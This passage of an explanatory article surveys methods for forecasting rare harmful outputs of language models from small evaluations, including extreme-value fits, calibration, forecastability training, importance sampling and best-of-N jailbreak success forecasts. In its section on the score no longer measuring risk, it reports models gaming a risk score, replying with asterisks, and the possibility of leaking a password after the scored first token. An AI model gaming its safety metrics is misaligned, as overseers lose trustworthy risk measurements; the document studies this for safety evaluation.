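If k stays at ten, a larger evaluation reduces this variation only by shortening the extrapolation. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, increasing the evaluation from 1,000 to 10,000 queries lowers the standard deviation from 2.2σ to 1.5σ. If the forecaster instead keeps fitting the top 1% of scores, k rises from 10 to 100 and the standard deviation falls to 0.7σ. Because kn/m then stays constant, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√m.

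### Choosing how many scores to fit

More scores mean less noise, but they also reach further down into the ordinary part of the distribution, where the tail may have a different slope. Applying the efficient forecast to normally distributed scores, again with m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, gives approximately these errors, in standard deviations of the scores:

| k | Average error | Standard deviation of the forecast | Root-mean-square error |
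|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | +0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50 | +0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | +1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Here the best k is between 10 and 20. With k = 100, the forecasts agree closely with one another and are nearly all too high. On a heavy tail, a larger k lowers the average forecast instead of raising it. For Pareto scores with exponent 2, where the true level is 316, the average forecast falls from about 79 with k = 10 to about 32 with k = 100.

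This penalty does not arise when the tail is exactly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the Gumbel-tail method's mean square error at a ratio of 8.2, relative to the variance of the scores involved in the forecast and its check. The error falls from 0.74 with 10 scores to 0.16 with 50 and 0.06 with 200. Varying the evaluation size between 250 and 4,000 changes these values by at most 4%, which confirms that k and R matter here and m hardly does.

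They suggest using this difference as a diagnostic. If the error shrinks as k grows, it probably came from noise, and if the error grows with k, the tail is probably curved or a mixture. The test requires known outcomes from several deployments, because either cause could make a single forecast change with k.

### When the fit uses every value

In a maximum likelihood fit to the whole sample, m matters directly. For exponential data, the formula from Gerrard and Tsanakas gives the chance that a new value exceeds the fitted one-in-n level as (1 + (log n)/m)^(−m). When m is large, this is close to

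(1/n) × e^((log n)²/(2m))

The second factor is the excess. At n = 100,000, new values exceed the fitted level 47 times as often as they should when m = 10 (by the exact formula), 1.9 times when m = 100, and 1.07 times when m = 1,000. To keep the excess constant, m only has to grow as the square of log n, much more slowly than n. An n/m ratio of 100 is therefore not a major problem, provided the exponential shape holds for the whole sample.

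A forecaster who assumes that shape holds only in the tail learns much less from the same data. Fitting the top ten of 1,000 scores and extrapolating to the one-in-100,000 level is nearly the same problem as fitting ten exponential values and extrapolating to the one-in-1,000 level. In both cases, new values exceed the estimated level more than five times as often as intended.

*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* gives the excess for 18 models, with samples of 5 to 200 values and stated levels up to one in 500. For the generalized extreme value distribution with γ = 0.3, ten values are far too few, since new values exceed the fitted one-in-500 level between one time in 15 and one time in 20. The stated and actual rates start to diverge beyond the one-in-10 level with 30 values, and beyond the one-in-50 level with 130. With 50 values, the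 actual rate at the one-in-500 level can be from one in 87 to one in 220, depending on the shape parameter.

When γ is negative, the fitted distribution has an upper limit, and in about half of samples that limit is below the true one. New values can then exceed the fitted limit, even though the fit gives them zero probability. In a version of the model with one predictor, such as a warming trend, this happens about 5% of the time with ten values and 0.1% with 200.

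The charts measure exceedances, while Patel and Schneider studied the levels themselves in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*. They simulated an ocean-covered planet whose climate is statistically the same at every longitude and in both hemispheres. By combining well-separated locations, they turned 248 simulated years into almost 13,000 years of data for each latitude. They cut these into segments of 10 to 100 years, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to each segment's yearly maxima by maximum likelihood, and compared the results with a fit to all the years.

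For daily rainfall at 40 degrees latitude, the median estimate from 10-year segments was too low for every level rarer than about one year in ten. With 30-year segments, it was only slightly low. The middle half of the estimates of the 1,000-year level spanned 28.6 mm with 10-year segments, 12.8 mm with 30-year segments and 6.8 mm with 100-year segments. An estimate of this level from a single segment of 30 or even 50 years could still be 20% too high or too low, an error the median doesn't show.

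The direction of the bias depended on the sign of γ. Where the true γ was negative, short segments made it look even more negative, and the forecast levels were too low. Where γ was positive, short segments tended to exaggerate it. Patel and Schneider then repeated the exercise with 500 years from a realistic climate model, in which temperature has a negative γ almost everywhere. Estimates from 10-year segments were up to 1.5°C too low for the 100-year temperature and, in parts of the tropics, far too high for the 100-year rainfall. The rainfall error did not follow γ but was largest where the yearly maxima varied most.

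Patel and Schneider found that the median of estimates from 10-year segments stayed too low however many segments they used, because combining estimates removes the noise but not the bias. The same problem affects language-model evaluations. Suppose a developer runs ten separate evaluations of 100 queries and uses each one to forecast a deployment of 10,000. On an exponential tail, each Gumbel-tail forecast has a mean error of about 1.5 local slopes, and so does their average. If the developer instead pools the 1,000 queries and makes one forecast, R falls from 100 to 10 and the mean error falls to about 0.8 local slopes.

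### A larger evaluation at the same ratio

Developers often want to forecast for more users as their testing grows, so m and n may increase together. A larger evaluation then reduces the error from curvature only for some tails. With k = 10 and R = 100, the efficient forecast for normal scores is 0.40 standard deviations too high on average at m = 1,000 and 0.17 too high at m = 100,000. For Pareto scores with exponent 2, the average forecast is about a quarter of the true level at both sizes, because this tail curves just as much further out.

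Real scores can be less orderly than either. Schwarzer and Niekum varied the evaluation size for their WildChat scores while keeping R = 10 and k = 10. If the tail's gradual straightening were the only factor, the average errors would approach the rank term's +0.79.

| Score | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 | m = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improbability of the reply's tokens | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
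| Total improbability of the reply's tokens | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |
| Length of the reply | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Toxicity | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |

Only the first score came close to that pattern, and it ended a little below +0.79. For total improbability, adding more data at the same ratio changed an overestimate into an underestimate, which then grew.

Rare kinds of query are a more stubborn problem. If a kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that the evaluation contains none of them and the deployment at least one is

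(1 − ε)^m × {1 − (1 − ε)^n}

At m = 1,000 and R = 100, this chance is above one half for every kind with a frequency between about one in 1,400 and one in 143,000. It peaks at 95%, for a kind that makes up one query in 22,000. Raising m to 100,000 and n to ten million makes these frequencies 100 times lower, but the peak is still 95%. At R = 10, the peak is 72%. More testing at a fixed ratio therefore shifts the range of kinds likely to be missed toward rarer ones, but does not eliminate it. Similarly, the evaluation maximum is still an underestimate in R/(R + 1) of cases. Whether the missed kinds matter depends on their scores, which may be no higher than those of other kinds.

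### What a larger deployment brings in

With m fixed, a larger deployment is likely to contain more kinds of query that the evaluation missed. A kind that makes up one in 50,000 queries has an 18% chance of appearing in a deployment of 10,000 and an 86% chance in a deployment of 100,000. Suppose that ordinary scores are exponential with σ = 1, and that this rare kind has the same distribution shifted up by 20. Q(10,000) is then 9.4, only slightly above the 9.2 it would be without the rare kind. But Q(100,000) is 20.7, while extrapolating the exponential line gives only 11.5. A developer could find the forecast accurate in most deployments of 10,000 and still forecast far too low for a deployment of 100,000.

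A small mismatch between test queries and real ones can cause the same kind of jump. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures of distance and still have one-in-n levels that differ by any chosen amount, if n is large enough. Their example adds a high-scoring group to the deployment that makes up two in every n queries. As n grows, the group's share becomes too small to affect either measure much, but a deployment of n queries still contains two from the group on average.

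## Can the bias be removed, or only allowed for?

A forecaster can correct a consistent error, but not one that changes unpredictably between deployments. Corrected plotting positions remove the average error of a line fitted to a few scores, calibrating priors allow for uncertain parameters, and weighting errors by their consequences adds a margin. None of these methods can reveal a rare, high-scoring kind of query that is missing from the evaluation.

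Schwarzer and Niekum compared remedies by the part of the error that each can change. The table adapts their comparison.

| Remedy | Rank error | Curvature | Rare kind missing from the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected plotting positions | Removes the average | No effect | No effect |
| Generalized Pareto fit instead of a line | Changes it | Reduces it if the fitted shape is right | No effect |
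| Calibration on past outcomes | Removes the average | Removes the part that varies in step with the forecast | Removes at most the average shortfall |
| Training the model | Can offset the average | Can straighten the tail | Can lower the rare scores, if the training carries over to new queries |

Importance sampling, interpolation between models and beta-binomial fits address a different problem, which is to measure the risk of queries the evaluator already has.

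### Learning from past misses

Post-hoc calibration uses earlier forecasts with known outcomes to correct new ones. Schwarzer and Niekum used a linear correction, with forecasts and outcomes expressed as log-probabilities:

corrected forecast = c + d × forecast

In the password experiment, c and d were chosen by least squares from 33 passwords for which every deployment prompt had been scored, then used to correct the forecasts for seven new passwords. The squared error fell by a factor of less than six.

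Calibration was also tested in a gridworld, a simulation in which an agent must cross an 8-by-8 grid to a goal without stepping on traps. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. An evaluation of 96 layouts usually contains none of the layouts with many traps, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. A layout's risk score is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. Calibration cut the squared error sixfold, or the typical error by a factor of about 2.4.

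Both experiments suit calibration, because the researchers mixed in the rare kind at the same rate everywhere and the forecasts tended to miss it in the same way. On real toxic prompts from WildChat, calibration cut the squared error by a factor of 1.4 to 4.3, compared with only 1.1 to 2.0 for a constant shift (d = 1). In the researchers' first password run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.08. That model was almost certain to give away the password on many prompts, so the original forecast error was already small.

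A learned correction fails when similar forecasts have different outcomes. Suppose the evaluations for two deployments look alike, so the forecast for the riskiest query is 0.1% in both. The actual probability turns out to be 10% in one deployment, which contains a rare kind of query, and 0.1% in the other. If past cases were split evenly between the two outcomes, the best correction on a log scale raises both forecasts to 1%. The average signed error is then zero, but one forecast is ten times too low and the other ten times too high.

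A correction learned at one deployment ratio can also fail at another. On an exponential tail, the Gumbel-tail method's average error is 1.0 local slopes at R = 20 and 2.3 at R = 1,000, so a shift learned at R = 20 would remove less than half of the error at R = 1,000.

### Training the model to fit the line

Forecastability training, which Schwarzer and Niekum propose, changes the model instead of the forecast. The developer takes a large set of prompts and splits it at random into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part. A line through the highest evaluation scores then forecasts the highest deployment scores, and the training adjusts the model to reduce

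loss = Σ w_j (forecast of the j-th highest score − actual j-th highest score)²

The sum covers the deployment scores that are too extreme to be expected in the evaluation sample. The j-th highest of n scores is about as rare as the highest of n/j scores, so one split tests forecasts for many deployment sizes. The weights w_j give each tenfold range of sizes equal influence. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

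The researchers draw a new split at every training step. When they used the same split throughout, the model learned to raise the scores of the particular prompts in the evaluation part, and the loss on new sets of prompts stayed orders of magnitude above the training loss.

The loss alone would also reward a model for becoming more dangerous. If a forecast is too low, raising the evaluation scores raises the forecast and reduces the error. In one run with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a mask that lets a score influence the training only when reducing the loss means lowering that score. Scores can still rise with the mask, because they all depend on the same parameters and lowering one can raise another.

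The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error on new passwords or layouts. "Direct training" means training the model to lower its risk scores, or to earn more reward, without regard to the forecast.

| Method | Password experiment | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Direct training | under 6 | 15 |
| Direct training, then calibration | under 6 | 26 |
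| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training, then calibration | about 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold cut in squared error reduces the typical error almost eightfold. In the gridworld, forecastability training did no better than direct training until the researchers added calibration. This suggests that forecastability training left errors that were more consistent from one set of layouts to the next.

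Part of such gains can come from squeezing the scores together, since every term in the forecast error shrinks with the spread of the tail. In the password experiment, training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the tail could have changed a lot. In a later version with stricter instructions to the model, the squared error fell 185-fold, but when the researchers rescaled the trained scores to undo the squeezing, the error was five times larger than before training. They regard the gain from squeezing as valid because the forecasts are closer to the outcomes, though it comes from a large change to the model rather than a straighter tail.

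For developers who want to change the model as little as possible, Schwarzer and Niekum replaced the mask with a rule that lets a lowered score return to its original value but penalizes any rise beyond it. They also penalized changes in the spread of the highest scores. The squared error then fell by a factor of 4.4 in the stricter password experiment and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. Forecasts improved for every new password and for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts.

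Straightening the tail can remove only part of the error. The best exactly straight tail with the same spread and no prompt riskier than before would have given factors of 4.7 in the password experiment and 6.2 on WildChat. About nine tenths of its remaining squared error comes from chance variation between splits, which straightening cannot remove. Fitting the line to more scores would help, because the best possible factor for a straight tail on WildChat rises from 4–9 with 50 scores to 22–31 with 200.

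Forecastability training also needs a lot of data. The password experiment used 33 training sets of 935 scored prompts each, about 31,000 in total. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluations. They tested it only on the kinds of prompt and layout they trained on, so their results don't show whether it would work on kinds nobody thought to include.

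### When the score stops measuring the risk

Training a model to lower its risk score can make the score a less reliable measure of risk, because the model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. For example, the password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could keep its score low and still reveal the password later.

Something similar happened in Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on WildChat, where the score was the probability of an offensive first word. They had penalised changes to ordinary behaviour, but had applied the penalty at the wrong point in the output. The trained models began almost every reply with two asterisks, and at three of the four model sizes most of the sampled replies consisted of asterisks. Forecast error and risk scores fell in all 12 runs, but the models had become useless. Direct training caused the same collapse. The researchers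 do not count these runs as evidence for their method. In the later minimal-change runs on WildChat, with the penalty at the right point, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The researchers checked for such shortcuts in the stricter password experiment using measurements that were not used in training. Five other forecasting methods, including a generalized Pareto fit, also became more accurate, with squared errors 153 to 632 times smaller. The researchers then sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none.

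The audit is good evidence against the shortcut of leaking later. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 8,064 independent replies would put the average leak rate for these prompts below about 0.04%. The audit does not rule out a much higher rate on some rare prompt, or a shortcut the researchers did not test.

### Measuring failures in a riskier model

Counting outputs gives an elicitation probability of zero for most rare behaviours. Importance sampling draws replies from a second model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Each harmful reply counts with the weight

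probability under the original model ÷ probability under the riskier model

and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the riskier model once in ten, with every harmful reply 1,000 times as likely as before. A sample of 500 replies from the riskier model then contains about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. In 95% of cases, 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful reply at all.

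In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, this method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out queries with no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples, because direct sampling gave no reference value for them. The saving is therefore well supported for probabilities around one in 10,000, but the test provides no check on estimates as low as one in a trillion.

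The weights make the estimate right on average, provided the riskier model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. But the estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose half of the original model's harmful replies are of a kind that the riskier model produces only once in 10,000 attempts. About 95% of samples of 500 will miss that kind and give an estimate of half the true value. The other 5% will usually contain one such reply, whose large weight makes the estimate more than ten times the true value. Direct sampling of rare events has the same pattern.

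The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a query with a true risk of one in a million will appear about 100 times riskier than it is.

Better estimates for known queries do little to correct a forecast for unseen ones. At a probability of one in a million, doubling the estimate changes the elicitation score ψ by only 0.05, which is a quarter of a local slope when σ = 0.2. In the password example, chance variation in the highest scores gave the Gumbel-tail method a much larger typical error, about three local slopes. Importance sampling helps these forecasts mainly by replacing zeros with usable scores, but it adds no information about kinds of query absent from the evaluation.

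An interpolation method from 2026 also uses a less safe version of the model, but it blends the two models' next-token predictions. The evaluator measures how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extends the trend to the original model. If compliance is 10% with a 60% share of the original model, 1% with 70% and 0.1% with 80%, a straight line on a log scale gives one in 100,000 for the original model. The trend was roughly straight in the reported tests wherever compliance was below 50%, but no theory guarantees this.

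The test used harmful prompts that a 4-billion-parameter model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which prompts would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Interpolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer sampled replies, or rollouts. However, the accuracy measure depended only on how the method ranked the prompts, so estimates that were each 1,000 times too low would have scored just as well. The result is therefore no evidence that the estimated probabilities are unbiased.

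A commenter described a case in which the extrapolation would go wrong. Suppose a model calls its user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe version uses "numbskull" often but almost never "buffoon". As its share in the blend grows, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so extrapolating back to the original model gives an insult rate of one in a million, when the true rate is 11 times higher.

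### Many attempts at the same query

Beta-binomial models use a few attempts at each query to forecast the results of many more. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in t independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The simplest forecast puts each query's observed success rate into this formula, but this forecast tends to be too low. A query with p = 1/200 has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts. The formula would then forecast a zero chance of success, although the query has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

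A beta-binomial model instead assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The forecaster fits both to the counts of successes and failures, so a count of zero no longer implies a probability of zero. For large t, the average success rate across queries is then about

1 − C t^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. A small α means that many queries have probabilities close to zero, so the success rate rises slowly.

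Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on programming and mathematics problems and on harmful requests. They had 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per benchmark, and used a small part of these data to forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. They also directed new attempts to the problems with the fewest successes so far, because those matter most for long forecasts.

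Their forecasts generally had a lower mean squared error than those of two older methods, and for some models the error was more than ten times smaller. One older method, which sorted the observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, consistently underestimated the success rate for large numbers of attempts. The other extended a straight line on logarithmic scales and often predicted success rates above 100%.

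In a simulation with only 256 attempts spread evenly across 64 problems, the typical error was 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 for the method with bins. The test favoured the beta-binomial fit because the simulated probabilities came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful queries to forecast the share that would succeed within 1,000. Their preferred version starts from the share s that has already succeeded after t₀ attempts:

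forecast = 1 − (1 − s)(t₀/t)^α

If 60% of queries have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.2, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 75%.

Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, the beta-binomial forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.) The simple forecast was too low in 11 combinations and exact in one. The beta-binomial forecast removed most of this downward bias but was still too low in nine combinations, by up to six points.

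More data will not correct a wrong assumption about the distribution. Kazdan and colleagues show that as attempts accumulate on a fixed set of problems, the forecast settles on the value implied by the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not be the true value. They also simulated a set in which half the problems succeed 30% of the time and the other half are impossible. The true success rate can never exceed 50%, but with few attempts per problem the fit could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecasts were too high.

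The error can be large. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as these problems (α = 0.7, β = 4.0) predicts a 98% success rate after 1,000 attempts. Starting from the observed 50% after 100 attempts, as Feng and colleagues do, lowers the forecast to 90%. This offers some protection against a wrong distribution, but the forecast here is still 40 points too high. In the simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, directing more attempts to the unsolved problems helped much more, because a long run of failures is evidence that a problem is impossible.

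Both papers also assume that attempts are independent, which excludes attackers who learn from earlier failures. Both mainly forecast further attempts at queries the evaluators already have, and such attempts cannot reveal a rare kind of query that the sample lacks. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to only 40 of their 159 queries, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points, but the other queries came from the same benchmark. They warn that the fitted parameters may change if the mix of queries changes.
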